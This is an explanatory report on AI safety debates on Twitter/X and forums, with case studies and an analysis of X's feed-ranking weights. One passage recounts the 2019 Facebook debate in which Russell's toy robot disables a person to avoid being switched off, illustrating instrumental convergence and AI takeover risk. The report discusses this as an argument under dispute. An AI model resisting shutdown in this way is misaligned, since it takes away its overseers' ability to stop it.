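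Testimony like this shows that someone had a particular reason and how it felt to them, but not how common that reason was. Apart from the writers Vaniver had contacted privately, everyone in the 2015 discussion was still reading LessWrong closely enough to find a long thread about its decline. People who had lost interest in the whole subject had no reason to comment.

### Could a blog and Twitter replace Facebook?

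In 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger from the same community, urged its members to give up Facebook, use blogs for longer pieces and put brief thoughts on a public Twitter account. *On Social Spaces* (2017), a reply by another member, agreed that Facebook's news feed was designed to take up people's time. But the author thought the proposal would fail because it left nowhere to try out half-formed ideas among friends. The reply had begun as a Facebook comment, and the author doubted they would have thought to write it as a blog post.

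On Twitter, anyone could search a person's old posts. Users could make their accounts private, but they couldn't show one post to friends and another to colleagues. Facebook and Tumblr allowed some of this separation, through friend lists or pseudonyms that were hard to trace. The author compared Facebook to talking at a party and Twitter to standing on a stage, and said conversations were even harder to follow on Twitter than on Facebook.

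Mowshowitz conceded in the comments that Twitter's lack of privacy ruled it out for some purposes, but he thought Facebook's privacy was largely an illusion, since a post to hundreds or thousands of friends was practically public. The author replied that they worried less about strangers than about relatives and former teachers, and that they hid posts from those people by sharing only with a selected list of friends.

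The author also disagreed with the common view that network effects make people almost impossible to move, and cited three attempts to move people. They had persuaded a group of Tumblr users to try the social network Diaspora. The users signed up and some posted, but they soon went back to Tumblr because Diaspora was buggy and lacked features they liked. An attempt to move people to Signal, a secure messaging app, ended with a party chat that repeated messages and that nobody could properly leave. But the author's friends did move to Telegram, another messaging app, which they tried because of its custom stickers and kept using because it worked well.

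These examples suggest that a small group of friends will move if the new service is better, but they are weaker evidence about a public debate. The Telegram group didn't need an audience, and a dozen friends can agree to switch over a weekend. An AI safety researcher who wants to argue with company staff, journalists and accelerationists has to go where all of them are.

### Whether safety researchers should argue on Twitter

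In 2024 LessWrong users argued about whether people worried about AI should spend more time on X. Supporters said that their opponents would otherwise go unanswered there. One added that ordinary LessWrong readers had few ways to help with AI safety and that this might be a small one. An earlier EA Forum post had argued more broadly that so few people understood the main ideas about AI risk that a little more awareness, including from posts on Facebook and Twitter, could snowball.

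Staying away from Twitter also makes it harder to know what opponents are doing. One commenter on *20 critiques of ai safety that i found on twitter*, a LessWrong post about e/acc and other critics, noticed that an account behind one of the critiques had disappeared, and suspected somebody in e/acc was trying to look like more people than they were. Another member thought the movement was genuine but admitted this was mostly an impression from having been on Twitter while it grew, and they had no evidence that would persuade someone who hadn't been there.

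The strongest objection in the 2024 thread was that X damages its users' thinking. One member argued that people on the site repeatedly seek quick approval, and that their thoughts gradually become more like tweets: "short, vague, lacking in context, status-driven, reactive, and conflict-theoretic". ("Conflict-theoretic" means treating disagreements as fights between interests instead of as honest mistakes.) The member thought this was worst for alignment researchers because their work depends on careful thought.

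A supporter of using X replied that few LessWrong readers were alignment researchers, and that many of them already spent idle time on X. The critic answered that the time mattered much less than the effect on habits of thought, which applied to everybody. Another participant had blocked X for more than half of the previous two years. When they did visit, they usually found people they respected arguing about uninteresting positions with opponents who seemed to have picked their side for political reasons.

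Several people looked for a compromise. One suggested writing long posts, sharing old ones, and staying reasonable when opponents were nasty. He or she also advised against letting X become one's main social life. Another asked about doing all thinking and writing offline and using X only to post the result, perhaps from an account reserved for AI. The critic agreed this was less harmful because it avoided the rapid back-and-forth. A third person, who also stayed off the site, thought people working on policy might have to use their discretion.

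Writing offline protects the writer but gives up much of what the supporters wanted. Someone who posts a link to an essay and leaves doesn't answer an opponent's reply, and the opponent's followers may never open the essay. A researcher who stays to answer is back in the loop the critic warned about. The compromise therefore suits someone who wants readers better than someone who wants to win an argument in public.

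The strength of the loop is also unclear. One reader asked the critic for more detail or a source, and another doubted that it would affect them much. Personal experience is poor evidence either way. People who already like quick, combative exchanges may be drawn to X, and those whose thinking has slowly changed may not notice. Experiments that alter what people see in their feeds can better separate these possibilities. The discussion also took place on LessWrong, where people who prefer long posts are likely to be overrepresented.

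Even people who favoured public argument disagreed about whom to argue with. On the EA Forum, one member advised ignoring e/acc, which they considered unpersuasive and politically weak, while still talking to more serious accelerationists. Another person, who said they were among the few with close social ties to both the AI safety and accelerationist communities, thought this view was out of date. In their view, e/acc had grown from a collection of anonymous Twitter users into an organised political force, partly in reaction to hostility towards open-source AI among AI safety people. When asked for evidence, they couldn't think of any that others could easily check. If they were right, ignoring e/acc was a mistake, but some arguments with it could also do harm.

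### Posting only on X

*Why is a significant amount of content by some rationality adjacent people*, a more recent LessWrong discussion, was about why some of the community's best-known writers were posting material on X that appeared nowhere else. Its main example was Yudkowsky, the person most associated with LessWrong, who was by then much more active on X than on the forum. The organiser of the diaspora survey had placed him on Facebook in 2016, so he seems to have moved to X by way of Facebook.

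One forum user who didn't want an X account read posts through a mirror site, but could no longer see one writer's posts after that writer restricted their account to followers. The user asked why people didn't copy the material to Quick Takes, LessWrong's section for short posts. One answer was that people on LessWrong expected too much substance for casual remarks. A regular X user said that most of their posts were replies, written to convince an audience or correct the record. These replies would make no sense on LessWrong without the posts that prompted them. The X user was a little sad that writing this way left less room for real conversation with the person they were answering, but thought that it improved public debate.

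This is good evidence that some people use the sites for different things, and it weakens the idea that every post on X would otherwise have been on LessWrong. It also shows that LessWrong readers without an X account can still read Yudkowsky's essays on the forum but miss most of his exchanges with people who don't write there.

Some participants thought that X brought out the worst in writers whose essays they admired. One said that Yudkowsky's essays taught them something, while his X posts left them frustrated and angry. Another accused a different popular writer of posting baffled questions about ordinary behaviour as deliberate bait, because X rewards a large following. A third thought that the writer was sincerely confused and had found that this part of their personality attracted replies. In this participant's view, people who are often puzzled by others do well on X because their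 puzzlement is easy to argue with. This matters for the 2024 dispute because, if the third participant is right, X can favour provocative posts even when nobody sets out to provoke, and a researcher's good intentions wouldn't be much protection.

### Screenshots of tweets

Some forum users won't discuss what people say about them on Twitter. One LessWrong user posted screenshots of tweets to argue that the phrase "AI safety" was getting a bad reputation. A reader replied that they ignored social media screenshots about LessWrong unless the person quoted also wrote good essays, on the theory that all real thinking on the internet happens in essays. They said that anyone doing something interesting in public would attract abuse, and that there was no point in reading it.

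The author answered that politicians and company leaders care about public perception, and would have a strong reason to keep their distance from people working on AI if Silicon Valley came to see those people as partisan censors. The reader advised giving up on such popularity contests, and objected that the author had confused machine learning developers with LessWrong users, two groups the reader thought hardly overlapped.

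Another participant defended the screenshots by comparing them to a barometer, which people can use to predict a storm without caring how it works. A bad argument may still help to predict how the people who make it will vote or act. But the screenshots are only useful for this if the views they show are common. A fourth participant pointed out that none of the quoted tweets had even 1,000 likes, and said they could find two tweets arguing the opposite for each one.

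## Case records of arguments on Twitter before October 2022

The surveys and forum threads record where people said they went, but not what happened when they argued there. Four arguments between 2019 and 2022 left enough of a record to work out who started them, who answered, and what people later took from them into a forum post or paper. Three took place mainly on Twitter. The fourth, the longest exchange about whether AI could get out of control, took place on Facebook.

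### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a sentence or two into several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI withheld it for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, and released a version with 124 million parameters instead. It called the decision an experiment and said AI researchers would eventually have to work out when to withhold their results.

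Many of the complaints on Twitter were about OpenAI's motives, and The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reproduces several. One user told Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, that the lab might as well call itself "AIGatekeeper". Matt Gardner, who worked on natural language processing, objected that journalists had seen results from the large model in advance while no researcher he knew of had. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Clark wrote that he wanted exactly this conversation, and asked how anyone should assess the risks of a model whose abilities only show up in testing. The Next Web thought he didn't get it, because researchers ended up arguing about overblown headlines.

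That is a fair description of the tweets, but some of them prompted longer and better work. Catherine Olsson, who had worked at OpenAI, asked on Twitter whether anyone had seen a compelling case for releasing the model. Jeremy Howard, whose group fast.ai teaches machine learning, hadn't, so he tried to write one the day after the announcement. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, guessed that training a copy would take 80 processors for a month and cost about $50,000, or $100,000 after some trial and error. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore give everyone else a couple of months to prepare. It wouldn't stop a foreign government, which could easily pay, and it would leave small organisations unable to study the technology or defend against it. Howard ended by saying that he didn't know what OpenAI should have done. (Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five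 years later*, put the cost of training a comparable model at around $20.)

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, ran essays on both sides. In *OpenAI*, Hugh Zhang argued that people learn to discount a deceptive technology once they know about it, as they did with Photoshop. Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, then pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of sample outputs. Zhang changed the essay to say that the unselected samples were much closer to OpenAI's showcase examples than he had thought. The correction now appears at the bottom of the essay, whereas people who read a mistaken tweet may never see its correction.

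The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, partly by challenging the common academic view that GPT-2 was nothing special. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 on a test of predicting a word from a long passage, against 99 for the previous best system. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better, and people score one or two. This sort of evidence is hard to fit into a tweet. TWIML's podcast episode *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI’s New Language Model* put OpenAI staff and their critics on a live panel, advertised as having "more nuance than Twitter's 280 characters allow".

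The best example of contact between strangers came that June, when Connor Leahy, a student, announced on Twitter that he had copied the full GPT-2 model and would release it on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, plus free computing time from Google. He defended his plan in an 11,000-word essay and asked anyone who disagreed to contact him by Twitter or email. Clark, Radford and a colleague talked to him for an hour but didn't convince him. He then talked to Buck Shlegeris of Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, and decided to keep the model private. Leahy hadn't changed his mind much about GPT-2 itself, but he had come to think that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns by then.

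*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post named after Leahy's second essay, gathered the background so that forum users could discuss it without having followed the news. Its author thought that news coverage and Twitter had selected for angry reactions, and searched the blogging site Medium for calmer ones. A commenter suggested that Leahy should have emailed OpenAI privately before announcing his plan. The author replied that this would probably have failed, and checked with Shlegeris, who confirmed that he wouldn't have talked to Leahy if the plan hadn't been public. The announcement therefore made possible the private conversations in which Leahy was persuaded.

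Another commenter said, less flatteringly, that Leahy listened because important people took him seriously. His copy was also weaker than the small model OpenAI had already released, so he gave up little by withholding it. In *Addendum*, a note on the model's quality, Leahy argued that this weakness didn't affect his main argument. He may be right, but his decision is limited evidence about what someone would do with a copy that worked.

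*GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many machine learning researchers criticised OpenAI, while people in AI policy largely approved. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. The dispute began with jokes and accusations but led to a good deal of serious writing, including policy work such as CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). Researchers still hadn't agreed on any norms by the end of the year.

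### Instrumental convergence on Facebook, October 2019

In October 2019 LeCun shared an opinion piece on Facebook that he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. A commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that LeCun had never addressed the main opposing argument, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that most goals give a system reason to seek power and survival. For example, a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it can't make money when it is off.

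Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on AI safety, supported Olds with a toy problem. A robot earns one point for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a probability p that a person will switch it off first, but the robot can disable that person without losing points. Its expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables them. Disabling the person is therefore the better choice whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

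Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. In the toy problem, if retaliation stops the robot with probability q, disabling the person earns 1 − q, which is better than leaving the person alone only when q is smaller than p. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem. Each was right about his own version, and they disagreed about which version a powerful machine would face. The original example supports Russell's point that a drive for power needn't be built in, but it doesn't estimate how likely power-seeking is.

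LeCun mainly replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards. He said they could add new terms to its objective when problems appeared, and could build a second machine solely to stop the first. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of a company noticing bad side effects and fixing them.

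Yoshua Bengio, another leading machine learning researcher, kept the discussion focused by asking LeCun to answer Russell directly and by summarising both sides. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wasn't. LeCun eventually listed several points on which he thought he and Russell agreed, and said they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio answered that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react.

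This argument was more substantial than most of what survives from the GPT-2 dispute on Twitter, and Facebook's format allowed LeCun to make five numbered points in a single comment. Olds raised the central objection before Russell or Bengio wrote anything, which weakens the idea that only Twitter let ordinary users challenge famous researchers. The thread probably went well partly because Bengio was there to moderate, and not only because it was on Facebook.

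The Facebook thread was hard to find. A LessWrong user copied it to the forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, fixing some typos and improving the formatting. One grateful reader called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate" and said they would never have come across the exchange otherwise. Between October 2019 and January 2023, nearly 40 posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum linked to the copy.

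One LessWrong user valued the debate as a record of what well-known researchers thought, but another, reviewing it later, found that nobody had significantly changed their mind and that the participants were confused about the underlying mathematics. A post linking to the debate presented formal results on when seeking power is the best strategy. Its author said they wouldn't send this work to LeCun and the others until it had passed peer review, evidently thinking that a conference paper was more likely to persuade machine learning researchers than another online argument.

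### LeCun and Gebru on bias, June 2020

PULSE was a Duke University model that turned a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one. On 19 June 2020 a Twitter user posted a version that anyone could try. The next day another user ran a blurred photograph of Barack Obama through it and got a picture of a white man. Brad Wyble, an associate professor at Penn State, wrote that the image revealed a lot about the dangers of bias in AI. LeCun replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that PULSE's network had been trained mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

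Timnit Gebru, technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, answered that she was sick of this framing and that the harms of machine learning couldn't be reduced to biased datasets. She asked LeCun to listen to people from marginalised communities and recommended a tutorial that she and Emily Denton had given at a computer vision conference. Earlier that year, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin had spoken about these problems at a conference where LeCun was president. Gebru complained that machine learning researchers had heard such talks and ignored them.

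LeCun's tweet could mean that biased data is one cause of bias or the only one. He later said that he had meant this particular model, and that he would have written "only when" if he had meant that biased data was the only cause. According to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer’s teachable moment on AI bias*, which is strongly critical of him, he blamed the omission on the brevity common on Twitter.

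Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford PhD student, collected the main tweets for The Gradient, including some good technical objections. One researcher pointed out that systems can amplify a small bias in their data. Another said that a system would produce different faces from the same American population depending on whether it minimised average or median error. LeCun replied that a primary cause of bias used to be engineers' choices about which features of an image a system should use. Modern systems learn the features themselves, so he thought the data was now the main source. He recommended showing each category of people equally often during training. Somebody else answered that doing so was also a choice about the algorithm.

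LeCun posted a 17-tweet thread on 22 June. It listed five sources of bias, including a system's objective and the way people deploy it, and ended by asking for a non-emotional discussion in which nobody assumed bad intent. The quarrel got worse despite the thread's length, so brevity can't have been the only problem. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objected that he had lectured Gebru without asking her a single question, and then told a Black woman scholar to control her emotions. LeCun said he had written the thread for everyone reading. Gebru wrote that she had better things to do, while LeCun's defenders thought he was arguing in good faith and described his critics as a mob.

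On 25 June LeCun used Facebook to share an anonymous Twitter user's complaint that the social justice movement was making debate harder. Later that day he told Gebru on Twitter that he admired her work and was sorry that the way he communicated had become the story. Gebru replied that it had become the story because it was part of a pattern of marginalisation. On 28 June LeCun announced that he was leaving Twitter and asked people to stop attacking her and his other critics. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), far too many of those who joined in had simply attacked LeCun or Gebru. He later returned to the site, where he argued with Yudkowsky in 2023.

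A leading machine learning researcher and a leading ethics scholar came into direct contact on Twitter, and in just over a week both had left the conversation. Many of those who stayed argued about LeCun's manners. Some of the practical discussion moved to Reddit, where one person complained of hearing plenty of anger but no clear recommendations. Another replied with inexpensive steps, such as giving more weight to underrepresented groups in the data and openly reporting any bias researchers found.

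Because of the argument, the PULSE paper gained a section on bias and a model card, a short document that reports how a model performs for different groups of people. The bias section cited a finding that 72.6% of faces in a set of AI-generated pictures were white. Gebru had helped introduce model cards the year before. AIhub's *AI in tweets* (2020) directed readers to the tutorial by Gebru and Denton, and to a paper on anti-Blackness in AI by Devin Guillory, one of LeCun's critics in the exchange.

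### Critics of AI safety and the slow spread of AGI talk, 2022

In 2022 a forum user posted *20 critiques of ai safety that i found on twitter*, a collection of tweets attacking AI safety, on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. The post acknowledged that many of the tweets were poorly reasoned, but said, without giving evidence, that they were influential and "widely circulated among AI capabilities researchers", who work on making AI more capable. A commenter on the EA Forum thought that only two of the people quoted, Giada Pistilli and Talia Ringer, were likely to appear in a typical machine learning researcher's feed. To the commenter, the other tweets seemed closer to in-jokes among people already near effective altruism or LessWrong.

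The commenter added that machine learning researchers might still think the case for AI risk was foolish, but didn't claim to know. The distinction matters because a researcher can dismiss AI safety without having seen any of the 20 tweets. One could test the claim about circulation by sampling authors from a machine learning conference and counting how many followed the accounts. That would miss tweets that reached them through reposts or the ranked feed, but it would be better than relying on anyone's impression of what other people see.

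The collection also records very little argument, because the critics wrote on Twitter and the replies are on forums that the critics may never have read. One reader who didn't use Twitter wanted more digests of this kind, but was confused about who all these people were. Another was encouraged, thinking the tweets weren't bad for a set chosen for being hostile and on Twitter. A third said that similar attacks on Mother Teresa could be found, but thought one criticism was compelling, that people's behaviour reveals a lot about what they really believe.

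The LessWrong essay on the slow spread of good AGI conversations, also from 2022, grew out of a Twitter exchange that included Oliver Habryka, who had led the forum's relaunch. The essay argued that there were already plenty of introductions to the subject. The problem was that researchers who came to take AGI seriously usually didn't tell their colleagues. They were afraid of sounding weird or of seeming to attack their own field, and scientists had little experience of holding back work because of its long-term effects. The essay recommended that people worried about AI be much blunter in public.

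If this is right, tweets are a poor guide to what machine learning researchers think, since people with unusual views are the least likely to post them. But commenters proposed other explanations. One had read most of the recommended introductions and found many of them old, vague or too long, with no easy way to tell which were worth the effort. Another wasn't surprised by the delay, saying that difficult ideas always spread slowly to a wider audience.

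A former researcher at a large technology company's AI lab described trying to discuss the dangers of AGI with colleagues over lunch. The subject distracted them from their work and implied that the work might be harmful. Colleagues also came to see the speaker as "one of those LessWrong people", whom they associated with hostility to social justice. The former researcher contrasted this with a recent open letter against Yannic Kilcher, who had trained a model on posts from a notoriously racist message board and used it to publish over 30,000 messages there without disclosing that a bot wrote them. Machine learning researchers readily accepted responsibility for addressing that case. The former researcher concluded that they choose which ethical problems to take on based more on social approval than on argument.

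That led someone to ask whether AI safety should try to become a mainstream concern, as fairness had. One person warned against an alliance with diversity activism, saying that activists would absorb the cause without helping it. The discussion was mostly about what ethics scholars and their supporters would do, but nobody in it spoke as one of them.

Participants also disagreed about whether short public statements work. One who had been at MIRI in 2014 thought an article by the physicist Stephen Hawking had barely affected public discussion of AI risk, while remarks by Elon Musk, including a tweet, had affected it hugely. Another replied that Musk was reacting to *Superintelligence*, a long book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A famous person's tweet may therefore spread an idea widely, but only after someone has worked it out at length.

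### What Twitter added and what it lost

Twitter mattered in these cases mainly because it put strangers of very different standing in direct contact. A student with an unreleased model got the attention of OpenAI staff, and an unknown user's picture of Obama started an argument among some of the best-known people in machine learning. These people might have met anyway at a conference or in a Facebook thread, but probably not within a day or two.

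Arguments on Twitter most obviously lost context. LeCun's remark about biased data was a reply about one model, but many people read it as a general theory. Short posts also left little room for evidence, although LeCun's 17-tweet thread shows that extra length doesn't help much once people are arguing about each other's conduct. Old arguments were also harder to find. The LessWrong essay on AGI displayed two images stored on Twitter's servers, which at least one reader couldn't see, and a forum search can't find words that appear only in a screenshot. Where the arguments are still easy to read, it is often because somebody copied them out and explained them.

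The arguments we know about are the ones people preserved because they involved celebrities, ended badly or interested the readers of a particular forum. LeCun appears in three of these four cases. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 exchanges between AI safety writers and machine learning researchers are hostile and the rest are civil. If people write up one in ten of the hostile exchanges and one in a hundred of the civil ones, the record would contain ten hostile exchanges and nine civil ones, so more than half of it would be hostile even though only a tenth of all the exchanges were. Large-scale studies of tweets avoid some of this bias.

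Famous cases can show that certain groups were in contact, though not how often. OpenAI staff argued with NLP researchers and a member of MIRI over GPT-2, AI safety proponents argued with mainstream machine learning researchers on Facebook, and machine learning researchers argued with ethics scholars about PULSE. None of the four records contains a sustained exchange between an AI safety writer and an ethics scholar. The two groups may have had such exchanges elsewhere on Twitter, but these cases give little reason to think they had a shared conversation that Musk's purchase could have broken up.

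## Changes to X after October 2022 and experiments on its feed

When people argued about GPT-2 and PULSE on Twitter, anyone could read the exchange without an account, an unknown user's reply could appear directly under a famous researcher's tweet, and academics could collect the tweets for free. Twitter changed all of this within eight months of Musk's purchase. It also published part of the code that ranks the feed, and several teams have tested how the ranking affects readers, though none of them studied arguments about AI.

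### New rules, 2022 to 2025

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Twitter relaunches a paid subscription with a verification badge and begins placing subscribers' replies higher |
| February to March 2023 | Twitter announces the end of free access to its API, the channel through which outside programs collect posts, and then introduces paid tiers |
| February to June 2023 | Subscribers get longer posts: 4,000 characters, then 10,000, then 25,000 |
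| April 2023 | For a short time, users can't like, repost or reply to posts that link to Substack, which has just announced a rival service for short posts |
| June 2023 | Visitors need an account to read anything; the company soon relaxes this for single posts |
| November 2024 | People whom a user has blocked can read that user's public posts again, though they still can't reply |
| November 2024 | New terms of service let X train AI models on users' posts |
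| March 2025 | Musk's AI company, xAI, buys X |

The badge used to show that an account belonged to the well-known person it named, but after the relaunch it mainly meant that somebody had paid. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that the released code also gave subscribers a boost in the feed. A student challenging OpenAI in the replies now started below the paying accounts unless they also subscribed, for about eight dollars a month.

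The rules on links and length encourage people to keep an argument on X. The Substack restriction was brief, but it affected a site where many people who write about AI publish their essays. In November 2024 Musk advised users to describe an article in the main post and put the link in a reply, and Social Media Today lists outside links among the things that reduce a post's reach. This makes it less attractive to write an essay offline and post only the link, which was one compromise from the 2024 LessWrong thread. A subscriber can instead paste the whole essay into X, but non-subscribers can't reply at the same length.

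Someone without an account can usually open a single post but can't follow the argument underneath it, which was the problem for the forum user who read X through a mirror site. Under the blocking rule, a critic whom a researcher has blocked can read the researcher's posts and mock them to other people, but can't reply to the researcher directly. X's defenders could argue that blocked users had always been able to see public posts by logging out, which was true until X required a login.

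Since the sale to xAI, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have argued in public on a site owned by a competitor. Most of them have stayed, but other people left. The new blocking rule, the new terms and the US election all came within about two weeks in November 2024, so it is hard to say which drove the surge to Bluesky. Soares, Lupinacci and Valiati (2025), in *The sky is bluer on the other side*, studied posts from those weeks and found that people arriving on Bluesky complained about X's atmosphere in general.

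### The end of free data

Paid access to data matters most for anyone trying to measure these effects. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that the company dismissed its algorithmic transparency team and largely closed off outside research through the API at about the time it published its code. The essay argues that data matters much more than code here. A ranking model learns from what users do, so the same code trained on different data can produce very different feeds, while different code trained on the same data tends to produce similar ones.

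Researchers lost a cheap way to record who replied to whom, data they need to study contact between groups. *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas, 2025) also mentions that discussion of academic papers on X has become harder to follow. Experiments were easier to continue, because volunteers can install a browser extension that copies or rearranges their own feed. Most of the studies below used one, but an extension captures only the volunteer's side of a conversation.

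### How the 2023 score worked

Twitter released the code for its feed on 31 March 2023. The software worked in much the same order as today's. It started with about 1,500 recent posts, around half of them from accounts the user didn't follow, and a neural network predicted ten kinds of reaction to each. The software added up the weighted predictions to score each post, then adjusted the scores, for instance to keep one author from filling the screen.

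The weights given earlier were 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. The largest positive weight, 75, applied to the probability that the user would reply and the post's author would engage with that reply.

Several independent readings of the code agree on these numbers. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights for likes, reposts and replies under their names in the code. Social Media Today quotes the weight of 75 from X's documentation. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics relayed a different early reading of the first release, in which a reply was worth 27 reposts. That figure may once have been right, since Landian News reports that Twitter replaced the weights soon after the release. It may also be a mistake, since a reply's weight of 13.5 is 27 times that of a like.

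Suppose a researcher posts a summary of a new paper. A particular user has a 5% chance of liking it, a 0.5% chance of replying, and a 0.1% chance of writing a reply that the researcher then answers. Leaving out the other terms, the summary scores 0.025 + 0.0675 + 0.075, or about 0.17. Another researcher posts that everyone working on AI safety is a fraud, then argues with people who reply. For this post, the same three chances are 2%, 3% and 1%, so it scores 0.01 + 0.405 + 0.75, or about 1.17. The accusation scores about seven times as much as the summary, although the user is less likely to like it. Nearly two thirds of its score comes from the chance that the researcher will answer the user's reply.

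The example is slightly unfair because the sum also had negative terms. In the fullest published table, from the marketing company PostEverywhere, a predicted negative reaction such as muting the author or asking to see less has a weight of −74, and a report has −369. A 1.35% chance of a negative reaction would lower the accusation's score to that of the summary. An annoyed reader therefore lowered the score of similar posts by muting the author but raised it by replying, as people who love arguing do.

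The weights applied to predictions, so a post with 100 replies didn't automatically get 1,350 points. The score also differed for each reader, so a machine learning researcher who never replied to anyone might have seen the summary first.

### What replaced it

That formula is no longer in use. Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish a new version within a week and update it every four weeks, and X released it on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A model based on Grok, xAI's chatbot, now makes the predictions, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*. The final score is still a weighted sum of predicted reactions. The January release didn't include the weights in use, which X published on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

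| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5, or 20 for an original post by a mutual follow |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | None listed |
| Copying the link | None listed | 20 |
| Asking to see less | −74 (with mutes and blocks) | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Under the August weights the paper summary scores 0.05 and the accusation 0.16, so the accusation's lead falls from about seven times to about three. A 0.25% chance that the user presses "not interested" on the accusation is now enough to erase that lead, compared with 1.35% under the old weights. A 0.5% chance that the user copies the summary's link to send to a colleague would add 0.10 to the summary's score, nearly closing the gap even if there were no chance of a "not interested" press.

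Reading time also counts, at 0.004 per second. If one user in twenty studies a long technical post for four minutes and the rest skip it, its expected reading time is about 12 seconds. That adds about 0.05, as much as the summary gets from likes and replies together. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a detailed reading of the August code, warns against treating such sums as exchange rates, because the model may rescale its predictions. In October 2026 Musk described work on better predictions of viewing time and of which posts people finish. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) found no explanation from X of how much weight these predictions would get.

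The software then adjusts the total in several ways. JOPR reports that it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author. It applies the same cut to replies and reposts from people the user does follow, so a careful answer to an argument starts at a disadvantage to the post it answers. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, and the third keeps 43.75%. If several posts from one conversation qualify, the feed keeps only the one with the highest score, so a reader may see a retort but miss a later concession.

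### More friends, fewer strangers

X raised the weight for mutual follows in July 2026. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the system had been missing this information, which made replies feel like a "battleground with people you don't recognize". Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the change to help clusters form around shared interests.

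The effect on contact between groups could be large. Suppose an AI safety researcher has a 3% chance of replying to each of two posts, one by a colleague who follows them back and one by an ethics scholar they don't follow. The reply term adds 0.03 × 20, or 0.60, to the colleague's post and 0.03 × 5 × 0.75, or about 0.11, to the scholar's. On this term, the feed favours the colleague's post by more than five to one. Homophily already makes mutual follows more common within a group than between groups. A change that reduces fights with strangers may also remove most of people's contact with those outside their own field.

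X kept adjusting the system. Peter Mick, a user who reads every release of the public code with an AI model's help, described its state in early December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. X's spam checker now labels posts that seem to fish for replies, and according to X's notes, predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of a post with that label. A like was worth 0.708 by then. If the label applied to the accusation, its score would fall to 0.014, below the 0.035 that the summary would get from likes alone. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could only guess that the rule was live. It is also unclear how the checker would treat a sincere question such as "what is the best argument against AI risk?", which also seeks replies.

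Outsiders can't yet confirm that X runs the code it has published. Musk promised in July 2026 to release everything after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that the two match, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Until then, experiments on real feeds are better evidence of what people saw than the weights are, but they are always somewhat out of date.

### What the ranked feed selects

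For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023: the first ten in the user's ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The team obtained the second set through the API shortly before free access ended. Users then rated all the tweets in random order. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety group at Berkeley, funded the study.

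The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with newest-first feed |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet, all subjects | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
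| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

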